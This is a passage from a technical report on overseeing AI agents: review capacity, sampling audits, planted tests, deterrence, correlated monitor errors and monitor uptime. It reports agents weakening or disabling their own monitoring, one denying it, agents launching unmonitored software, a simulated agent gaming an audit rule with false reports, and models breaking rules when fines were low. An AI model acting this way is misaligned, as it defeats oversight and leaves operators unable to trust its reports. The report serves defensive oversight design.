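A person may also be given too little to review. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system to divide image-classification tasks between a model and a simulated person who improves during a short warm-up and then tires. The system keeps the person's workload between a lower and an upper limit, and it was more accurate than systems that assume a person's performance never changes. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people so that they stay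 engaged and keep the skill to judge hard cases.

### Severity tiers

A ceiling forces the operator to decide which cases a person should review. Reid and colleagues propose that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are irreversible, novel, far-reaching or uncertain. Claude Code already works partly this way. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that it asks before deleting certain critical folders, even in the mode that skips other checks, unless the user has turned that prompt off. An operator might extend the idea as follows:

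| Action | Normal treatment | Treatment when reviewers are at capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a project file under version control | Allow and log | Allow and log |
| Deleting a folder that has a backup | Monitor decides, agent retries if blocked | Same, with no appeal to a person |
| Changing a production database | Person approves | Wait |
| Sending secrets outside the company | Block | Block |

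Somebody has to commit to such rules in advance. When Yan let participants write their own rules, they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action individually. A company's defaults should therefore settle the clear cases. The remaining prompts should state whether the action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends. The study's participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

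### When the queue is full

If flags arrive at 60 an hour and reviewers can handle 50, the backlog grows by ten an hour, and after an eight-hour day a new case waits more than an hour and a half. Hurrying the reviewers or approving anything that has waited too long raises the miss rate without any visible change in the rules. Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. Slowing the agents works quickly, because an agent waiting for an answer makes no new requests.

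Reviewers should start with the cases that have the largest expected loss, which is the probability of a violation multiplied by the harm it would do. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a 2% chance of a violation 1,000 times as bad has an expected loss of 20, while a 50% chance of one five times as bad has an expected loss of 2.5. Sorting the queue by probability alone would put the second case first.

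Requests at the bottom of the queue may expire before anyone reviews them, so the operator needs a rule for handling them. If the action is reversible and the likely damage is small, the software can allow it and log it for later inspection. If the action is irreversible, the software should refuse it, and the agent should report the unfinished step to the user. The operator should count these refusals, because a steady stream of them means the agents are generating more risky work than the company's staff can supervise.

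## How much auditing it takes to know the error rate

Reviewers who check only flagged cases learn how many of the flags were correct, but almost nothing about the violations the supervisor missed. To learn about those, an operator has to spend part of its audit budget on cases the supervisor didn't flag, and most of those reviews will find no violation.

### Catching, measuring and deterring

An audit can catch violations, measure how many the supervisor misses, or deter future ones. To catch as many as possible, auditors should examine the most suspicious cases. To measure misses, they need a sample in which every case had a known chance of selection. To deter violations, they have to audit often and unpredictably enough that committing one isn't worth the risk.

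The US Internal Revenue Service audits some tax returns because a statistical model rates them as likely to be wrong. In a separate program, it has audited roughly 15,000 others a year at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used past audits to simulate a single budget of 600 audits a year for both purposes. Always choosing the returns with the largest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million over the simulated period, compared with $12.7 million for random selection, but gave an estimate of the average underpayment that was off by about 16%. With 10% of the audits chosen at random, the error fell to about 6% and the total recovered was still $41.3 million.

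Auditing only suspicious cases distorts the estimate of the error rate because auditors never see the tax returns that the model wrongly scores as low-risk. The same happens when an AI monitor scores a violation as harmless. Below-the-line testing at banks only partly solves this problem because it samples cases just under the alert threshold.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose auditors examine $n$ randomly chosen unflagged actions and find no violations. If a share $p$ of all unflagged actions are violations, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, known as the 95% upper bound:

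$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

To show that fewer than one unflagged action in 10,000 is a violation, auditors therefore need about 30,000 clean cases. At ten minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. A supervisor that meets the target may still fail the test. If its true rate is one in 20,000, a sample of 30,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no violations. If the sample contains one violation, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditors would need about 47,000 cases in total.

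This bound applies to the share of unflagged actions that are violations, not the miss rate. Suppose a supervisor catches 720 violations among 100,000 actions, and the auditors have shown that fewer than one in 10,000 of the unflagged actions is a violation. The supervisor then missed fewer than ten violations, so its miss rate is below about 1.4%. But if it caught only nine, the same bound means its miss rate could be more than 50%. When violations are that rare, the auditors could conclude from 5,000 hours of clean audits only that the supervisor catches roughly half of them or more.

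Auditors also miss some violations, so they have to check more actions. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many transcripts of AI tests someone must check to rule out a 5% rate of flaws. A perfect reviewer would need 60 clean transcripts. The researchers assumed that people notice 80% of flaws and AI scanners 50%, so people would need 75 and scanners 120. By the same reasoning, reviewers who notice 80% of violations would need 37,500 clean actions instead of 30,000.

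False alarms by the auditor can distort the result even more. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has an AI model label a daily sample of posts to estimate what share of views go to content that violates its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) shows that if 0.1% of views go to violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the violations it reports are false. The estimate is then nearly twice the true figure, whereas missing 10% of violations would lower it by only a tenth. The obvious remedy is for a second reviewer to check every case the first one flags, which takes little work because there are so few.

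### The margin of error in a small test

Measuring a miss rate directly requires a set of known violations, and these sets are often small. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code missed nine of 52 real cases of overreach, or 17%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit such a result. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of cases, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

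$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For nine misses in 52, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. An operator who expects 100 violations a month should therefore plan for nine to 30 misses.

The simpler textbook method takes the observed error rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 7% to 28%. It fails badly when the audit finds no errors. If the classifier had missed none of the 52 cases, the textbook interval would have had zero width, wrongly implying that the true miss rate was exactly zero. The Wilson interval would have run from zero to about 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests of AI models, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Wilson for yes-or-no outcomes.

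Estimating a 17% miss rate to within three percentage points would take about 600 known violations. If one action in 1,000 is a violation, auditors would have to read about 600,000 randomly chosen actions to find that many.

### Sampling risky cases more heavily

Stratified sampling reduces the amount of auditing needed. The operator divides the cases into groups, called strata, samples the riskier groups more heavily, and weights each group's result by the group's share of all cases.

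Suppose a supervisor leaves a million actions unflagged. Of these, 10,000 scored just below the threshold, and 100 of those are violations. The other 990,000 scored much lower and contain only ten violations. A simple random sample of 3,000 actions would probably contain no violations, and the auditors could then conclude only that the supervisor missed fewer than about 1,000. If they instead sampled 1,500 actions from each group, they would find about 15 violations in the group just below the threshold. They would then estimate that this group contains about 100 violations, with an interval of roughly 60 to 160.

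However, the auditors would probably find no violations among the low-scoring actions, and 1,500 clean cases there would still be consistent with almost 2,000 missed violations. Stratified sampling therefore gives a good estimate of the violations among actions the supervisor scored as somewhat suspicious, but a looser upper limit on the violations among those it scored as harmless.

Pinterest gives each post its own chance of selection instead of dividing posts into a few groups. That chance is proportional to the post's views multiplied by a risk score. Pinterest corrects for this afterward by counting a post with ten times the chance a tenth as much. Dobi and colleagues report that samples chosen this way contained six to 11 times the share of violations found in samples chosen by views alone.

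Every post has some chance of selection, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a simulation, a severe decline in the score's quality widened the interval by 63% and left the average estimate almost unchanged. Relying too heavily on the score also widens the interval. The most extreme setting that Dobi and colleagues simulated gave an interval 2.9 times as wide as a moderate setting did. A low-scoring violation rarely enters such a sample, but when it does, it represents a huge number of posts and the estimate jumps. The ideal sample would contain only the supervisor's errors, but *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that drawing it would require already knowing the correct labels.

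### Planted tests

An operator can avoid searching for rare violations by planting some. With 600 planted violations, it can measure a 17% miss rate to within three points, however rare real violations are. If the supervisor is software, nobody has to review the results, because the operator knows which cases it planted and can count how many were flagged. The operator can also use the miss rate to estimate the base rate. If a supervisor misses 10% of planted violations and catches 720 real ones, there were probably about 800 real ones. These estimates assume that the planted violations are as hard to catch as the real ones.

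Airports have used planted tests for years to check baggage screeners. The X-ray machine sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, then records whether the screener notices it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if they miss too large a share of these images.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of projected threat images. They asked 51 professional screeners to rate the realism of a sample of 600. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, usually because the weapon seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or sat where no attacker would leave it. They judged 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared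 with 8% of those projected onto bags.

The researchers concluded that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. As a rough estimate, if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall, so they would have missed about 18% of realistic threats instead of 12%. The true miss rate could be higher, because even a realistic planted image may be easier to spot than a carefully hidden weapon. But screeners who did better on planted images also did better on a separate certification test. Planted tests are therefore more reliable for comparing two reviewers, or the same reviewer in different months, than for estimating the absolute miss rate.

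An operator can make planted tests of an AI monitor more realistic by copying real violations and changing the names and details. It can then train a simple classifier to tell the planted cases from ordinary traffic. If the classifier relies on something other than the violation itself, such as an unusual file name, a monitor could use the same clue. Because planted tests cover only known kinds of violation, the operator also needs some random audits.

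### When audits deter

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating a crime as a calculation in which the offender weighs the gain against the chance and cost of getting caught. If a violation brings a gain $g$ that the violator keeps, and an audit leads to a penalty $F$, an audit probability $a$ deters when

$$a > \frac{g}{F}$$

Suppose a company saves $2,000 a month by switching off a monitor, and the penalty for doing so is $100,000. A monthly audit probability above 2% makes the violation unprofitable. If auditors would notice the missing monitor only half the time, the audit probability has to exceed 4%.

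The auditor also has incentives, and economists model its interaction with the audited party as an inspection game. If an audit costs $100 and a catch is worth $2,000 to the auditor, auditing pays only when more than 5% of cases are violations. Once audits have deterred most violations, the auditor saves money by stopping, and the violations return. In equilibrium, the auditor checks with probability $g/F$ and 5% of cases are violations. Doubling the penalty halves the number of audits but leaves the violation rate at 5%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in AI training, where a stronger penalty for one model weakens another model's incentive to audit it. An operator can avoid this by committing to an audit rate and keeping to it even when the audits find nothing.

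Deterrence works on software only if a penalty changes what the software later does. If the company that runs the software has to pay, it can buy a better monitor, restrict an agent's access or switch to an agent that breaks fewer rules. Penalties can also change the software through training. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small coding model together with an auditing model and kept adjusting the rewards for both. This reduced incorrect code that the model presented as correct by as much as 52% relative to the best alternative they tried.

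A penalty has much less effect on an agent that neither bears its consequences nor learns from it. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built a simulated town in which AI agents could steal, start fires and attack each other. Punishing an agent did not change its later behavior, and in one study the median time before a punished agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Software that blocked crimes before they took effect reduced them to zero. The evidence on punishment is narrow, because every agent used a Grok model and one agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, received 54 of the 57 punishments in that study. The researchers had also helped design the system they tested.

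Telling an agent about the penalty for breaking a rule can change how often it complies, and sometimes makes it comply less. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) asked 12 models to choose a supplier under a rule that required environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated only the rule, Gemini 3 Flash always followed it. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it followed the rule in 34% of trials. When the prompt described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it always followed the rule.

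Becker's formula fits this pattern. A $2,400 fine cannot deter someone from saving $2,400 unless an audit is certain, while a $7,200 fine deters if the chance of an audit is above one in three. The model seems to have made this calculation for the company, since it would never pay the fine itself. Five of the 12 models obeyed just as often when the prompt mentioned the small fine, and some of the smaller declines may be due to chance, because each figure comes from at most 25 trials. Still, an operator should state a rule as a command and leave weak penalties out of the prompt.

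Audits can also reward concealment if the system's own reports determine what the auditors check. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to report how much each part of their input had influenced an answer. A verifier tested some of the reports by changing one part at a time, mostly choosing parts the model had called important. A simulated agent that maximized its score under this rule reported that 37% of the parts had no influence, because this let it avoid the checks. When the researchers assigned 10% of the checks regardless of the reports, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful.

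Real models usually behaved this way only when the researchers explicitly stated the payoffs, so the problem may be small now. It could grow if developers train agents on audit results. An agent that rates the risk of its own actions could learn to rate them all as low, which is a good reason to audit some low-rated actions too.

### Cheap checks that decide when to audit

Having an AI model examine every action is expensive, so an operator may use simple rules to choose which ones it examines. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) call these rules a gate in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. A rule might match one risky command, or a sequence such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule matches, an AI auditor examines the action in the context of the agent's earlier steps before the action runs.

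The researchers began with a rule that sent the auditor almost every action that could change something or send out information. Another model then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed violations and false alarms. The final test used recordings of 149 runs, 81 of them unsafe, on 72 workplace tasks that weren't used in the tuning.

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Tokens per run |
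|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used less than a third of the tokens that full audits did, so an operator could cover more than three times as many runs for the same money. Suppose 1% of runs are unsafe and the budget would pay for full audits of 1,000 runs, which would catch about eight unsafe runs. For the same budget, the tuned gate could cover about 3,270 runs and catch about 24 unsafe ones.

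If the operator has the budget to cover every run either way, the choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In 10,000 runs, 100 of them unsafe, the gate would miss about nine more unsafe runs but raise about 580 fewer false alarms. It would be the better choice unless a miss were more than about 67 times as bad as a false alarm, even before counting the tokens it saves.

These rates are uncertain. Full auditing and the tuned gate differ by only seven detections and four false alarms. The AI provider's safety filter also blocked some of the audits, and the researchers counted each blocked audit as a detection. Of the tuned gate's 59 detections, 14 depended entirely on these blocks, and without them its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. On a separate validation set, the tuned gate flagged 24.2% of safe runs. If that rate held in ordinary use, the reduction in false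 alarms would disappear.

Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned gate missed. In five of them, the gate had not sent the crucial action to the auditor. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser, which the log identified only by number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. Zhang and colleagues discovered these misses because they had also audited every action for comparison. An operator that uses only the gate would have to audit a sample of the skipped actions to find such misses.

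### Dividing one budget

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month and its reviewers have 1,000 hours to examine them, enough for 6,000 actions at ten minutes each. If the company sets the supervisor's flagging threshold to match that capacity, the supervisor will flag 6,000 actions and the reviewers will have no time for random audits. Suppose also that violations make up 20% of the 2,000 most suspicious flagged actions, 5% of the next 2,000, and 1% of the last 2,000.

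The table compares four ways to divide the reviews, assuming reviewers recognize every violation they see. The random cases come from the 994,000 unflagged actions. The last two columns give the 95% upper bound on violations among those actions if the random cases contain no violations.

| Flagged cases reviewed | Random cases reviewed | Violations caught per month | Monthly misses ruled out above, after one month | Monthly misses ruled out above, after a year |
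|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 520 | no limit | no limit |
| 5,400 | 600 | 514 | 4,970 | 410 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,490 | 120 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 750 | 60 |

Reviewing 2,000 random cases a month looks like the best choice here. The company catches 20 fewer violations a month, or about 4%, than if it reviewed only flagged cases. If the random audits find no missed violations for a year, it can conclude that its flags include at least 80% of all violations. Doubling the random audits again would mean catching another 100 fewer violations a month, and would lower the upper bound on missed violations after a year by only about 60.

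The yearly figures hold only if the agents and the supervisor stay much the same, because a sample from an old version is weak evidence about a new one. After a major update, the company could review more random cases for a month or two and then return to the usual division. These audits probably won't deter misconduct by themselves. Each unflagged action has only a 0.2% chance of review, so a penalty would have to be about 500 times the gain from misconduct to deter it.

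If the reviewers find one violation among their 2,000 random cases in a month, the best estimate is that the supervisor missed about 500, as many as the reviewers caught. The true number could be anywhere from about a dozen to 2,800. A larger random sample would narrow that range slowly, and the company would usually learn more by searching the whole log for actions like the one the reviewers found.

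## When the supervisor fails together with the system it supervises

An operator whose monitor keeps missing violations may add a second monitor. If both examine every action and either can block it, a violation gets through only when both miss it. If each misses 10% of violations, multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of 1%. But this figure is correct only if the second monitor catches the violations that the first missed as often as it catches the rest.

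### Why 10% times 10% can be 7%

Suppose 90% of violations are ordinary and 10% are hard to detect. Each monitor misses 2% of the ordinary ones and 82% of the hard ones, and within each group, the monitors' mistakes are independent.

| | Share of violations | Missed by each monitor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 67.2% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

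Together the monitors miss about 6.8% of violations, nearly seven times the rate expected from multiplying their individual miss rates. Of the violations that get past the first monitor, 82% are hard, and the second monitor often misses those too. Even ten such monitors together would miss 1.4%, more than two independent ones would.

The general formula adds a term for the correlation $\varphi$ between the two monitors' misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if two equally good monitors always miss the same violations:

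$$\text{both miss} = m_1 m_2 + \varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

In the example, $\varphi$ is 0.64. An operator can also measure the joint miss rate directly by giving both monitors the same planted violations. Among 200 violations, about two joint misses would be expected if the monitors missed independently, and about 14 at the example's joint miss rate, so a modest test can distinguish the two cases. No practical test can do so at the extremely low failure rates that aircraft software needs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at those rates.

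A supervisor can also share blind spots with the system it supervises. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of ordinary violations and 82% of hard ones. If an agent attempts 900 ordinary violations and 100 hard ones, the monitor misses 100 of the 1,000, or 10%. A better agent might recognize most of the ordinary violations as wrong and attempt only 100 of them, along with the same 100 hard ones. The monitor would then miss slightly fewer violations, 84, but its miss rate would rise to 42%. A miss rate measured on one agent's violations may therefore be far too low for another agent that shares more of the monitor's blind spots.

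### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran each one on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

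Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 tests on which two or more failed. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from the two universities shared failures. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different ways. These faults arose because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because of the specification, and people who had never spoken to each other got those parts wrong in the same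 way. The most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with other versions.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still improve reliability, but by less than the theory predicted. Interest in the method has revived because AI has made additional versions cheap to produce (*Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026).

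### Language models share errors too

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and those of 349 models to a second set. When two models in the first group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. In the second group, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

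These figures show which wrong answer the models chose, not how often both were wrong. A monitor that can only allow or block has just one way to miss a violation, so the 60% does not give a joint miss rate.

A judge that resembles the model it is judging may also be too lenient. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) had nine models decide, without an answer key, whether answers from 39 models were correct. The researchers measured the similarity of each pair of models by how much their answers overlapped beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored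 higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even when the models came from different developers. This is a correlation, measured on exam questions rather than agents' actions. But if the trend continues, it will become harder to find a capable monitor whose errors are independent of those of the system it supervises.

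The most useful follow-up for anyone buying several monitors is Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had each labeled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli used a standard formula to convert this into an effective number of independent votes, where $k$ is the number of judges:

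$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

Nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and five to about 2.0. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. People disagreed about many of these pairs, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. Still, the panel was equivalent to a similar number of independent votes on a different test, where it did much better.

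Results on other subjects are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. This suggests that a monitor could catch more bad actions by blocking an action if any model objects instead of taking a vote, but the operator would then have to accept the false alarms of all 15.

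### Choosing a second supervisor

The easiest remedy is to stop a model from reviewing its own work in the conversation where it did the work. Starting a new conversation requires little more than the computation to read the action again. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one coding test, the chance that a correct program received a higher rating than a faulty one fell from 99% in a new conversation to 89% when the model rated its program in the same response. Merely telling the model that it had written the code did not produce the bias. The bias was weak or absent on actions from other sources, so a standard test set made up of such actions can make a self-monitor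 look better than it is.

Using a supervisor from a different model family can reduce shared failures further. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models that checked answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family, and checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. But the operator has to pay a second supplier, send it data that may be confidential, and set a separate threshold for its model. The gain may also be small. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that on rough numerical estimates, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families, and 30 estimates from different models were worth fewer than two independent ones.

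Different inputs can help more than different models. Three monitors that read the same forged invoice may all approve the payment. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had twelve small monitors from four model families check each payment against one of three separate records. A rule that required approval from monitors reading at least two different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4% and was no safer. However, somebody has to maintain the separate records, and they may not exist when monitors have to judge what a user meant, because the only evidence may be one ambiguous message.

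Another remedy is to add fixed rules alongside the learned monitor. Zanolini found that adding a program that compared the fields in the records made the group more robust, because persuasive wording had no effect on it. A fixed rule catches only what its author thought of, as Kezendirane's test with an unfamiliar exploit showed, but adding one can still help more than adding a second monitor. In the worked example, a rule that catches half of the hard violations and no ordinary ones misses 95% of all violations. Adding it to one monitor lowers the miss rate to 5.9%, compared with 6.8% from adding a second monitor with a 10% miss rate. An operator should therefore choose the second supervisor by testing candidates on the violations the first one misses.

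### A stronger monitor from the same family

A developer will often catch more violations by adding its own best model as a second monitor than by adding a weaker, more independent one. Suppose the current monitor misses 10% of violations, and a stronger model from the same family misses 4%, all of which the current one misses too. Using both leaves a miss rate of 4%. Pairing the current monitor instead with a fully independent one that misses 30% would give a joint miss rate of 3%. But if the two monitors' misses had a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, the joint rate would be about 8.4%. The weaker monitor is the better addition only if the correlation is below about 0.07, far lower than Kohli found between most families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the general point that a lower correlation between errors doesn't necessarily mean that fewer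 errors overlap.

The evidence on whether stronger models check their own family's work better is mixed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a larger Qwen model was better than a smaller one at telling its own right answers from its wrong ones. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models made more accurate judgments overall but tended to accept more of the wrong answers that they or related models had produced, which is equivalent to a monitor missing a violation. The developer's 4% is therefore convincing only if it was measured on violations by the agent that the monitor will supervise.

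### When no monitor is watching

All these miss rates assume that the monitor is running and sees the action. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring during ordinary coding work. *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (Méndez, 2026) dates the incidents to October 3 and 6 and reports that OpenAI considered neither among its most severe. In the first, according to *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026), the monitor kept recording but its alerts reached nobody. In the second, a piece of software lost its monitor, and the agent later denied having removed it. Nothing stopped either run automatically.

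OpenAI said that both agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thinks this may be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation yet. Knowing why the agents did it would help predict what they will do next, but the operator loses the monitor whatever the reason. Running the monitor on a test set would not have revealed the problem, because its ability to recognize a violation hadn't changed.

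OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent that was still supervised started new software that was not monitored. Customers who build on OpenAI's models can have similar gaps. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's documentation for a system that reviews customers' agents, explains that the system does not cover some types of request and that others can trigger alerts but not an automatic stop. The review also runs alongside the agent's work, so an action may finish before the system flags it.

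### Coverage, uptime and catch rate

An operator can include these failures by multiplying three numbers:

$$\text{effective detection} = \text{coverage} \times \text{uptime} \times \text{catch rate}$$

Coverage is the share of actions that the operator has arranged to monitor. Uptime is the share of those actions that occur while the monitor is working and its alerts reach someone who can respond. With 95% coverage, 99% uptime and a 90% catch rate, the monitor catches 84.6% of all violations and misses about 15%, compared with 10% if coverage and uptime were perfect.

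| Improvement | Effective detection |
|---|---|
| None | 84.6% |
| Raise uptime from 99% to 99.9% | 85.4% |
| Add a second monitor like the one in the worked example | 87.7% |
| Raise coverage from 95% to 99% | 88.2% |

Closing most of the gaps in coverage helps slightly more than adding a second monitor, and it may be much cheaper. With the original gaps, even a perfect monitor would detect only 94% of violations.

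The product is valid only if violations are as common outside the monitor's view as within it, which again assumes independence. If violations are five times as common during outages, a monitor with 99% uptime is running for only about 95% of violations. A higher rate during outages is plausible when the agent causes them, since an agent that misreads one instruction as permission to remove a monitor may misread others. The operator should therefore measure coverage and uptime separately for the riskiest work.

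The operator can measure the monitor's uptime by regularly sending a harmless planted test through each workload and checking that an alert arrives. If the monitor breaks twice a month, an hourly test finds each fault after half an hour on average, so the monitor is down unnoticed for about an hour a month. With a weekly test, it is down unnoticed for about seven days a month. The agents should not be able to change the test or its recorded results.

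The operator also has to decide what agents should do during a monitor outage. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Agents could similarly stop whenever their monitor is down. If agents take 100,000 actions a day, 100 of them violations, and the monitor is out 1% of the time, stopping delays about 1,000 actions a day and prevents about 0.9 misses. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 1,100 times as bad as a delay. It would make more sense to let most actions continue and review the log later, stopping only those that nobody can undo.

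### Supervising the supervisor

A supervisor of the supervisor can do two jobs. One is to check that the monitor is running, which a simple program can do without judging any of the agent's actions. If it catches and repairs 90% of outages immediately, uptime in the example rises from 99% to 99.9%, and effective detection rises by about 0.8 percentage points. Another program that checks this one in the same way would add less than 0.1 points. The first check is well worth having, but after that the operator would gain far more from better coverage.

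After the October incidents, OpenAI specifically instructed the AI reviewer that approves its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. The incidents happened even though the company already required this reviewer for all internal use of its coding agent and expected it to protect security measures, so a second AI supervisor does not guarantee protection. OpenAI also plans to require a documented case for how it will monitor each category of workload, and to automatically shut down workloads that fall short. That rule is probably the stronger protection because it depends less on a model interpreting an instruction correctly.

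The other job is to judge the agent's actions again, and here shared errors quickly reduce the benefit of adding monitors. Suppose each monitor in the worked example also flags 1% of harmless actions, independently of the other monitors. Among 100,000 actions with 100 violations, a second monitor catches about 3.2 more violations and adds about 990 false alarms, so it is worth adding if a miss is more than about 305 times as bad as a false alarm. A third catches only 1.2 more violations and adds nearly as many false alarms, so a miss would have to be more than about 790 times as bad. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves more generally that adding judges cannot increase the independent evidence without limit as long as their errors remain positively correlated.

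Each additional supervisor is another component that can fail. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can even lower a system's reliability by adding components. If agents must stop whenever any supervisor is down, two supervisors with 99% uptime each can halt work up to 2% of the time, and five can halt it up to 5% of the time.

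## Which errors the law excuses in finance and on platforms

Extra supervisors reduce errors but don't eliminate them, and the law often decides who bears the cost of those that remain. A customer might sue a bank that wrongly reported them for money laundering, and a regulator might fine the same bank for failing to report a launderer. A rule excuses an error when it blocks or limits such claims. Few of these rules mention a threshold, but they change which threshold suits the operator best by changing the relative costs of wrongful and missed reports.

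### How an excuse moves the threshold

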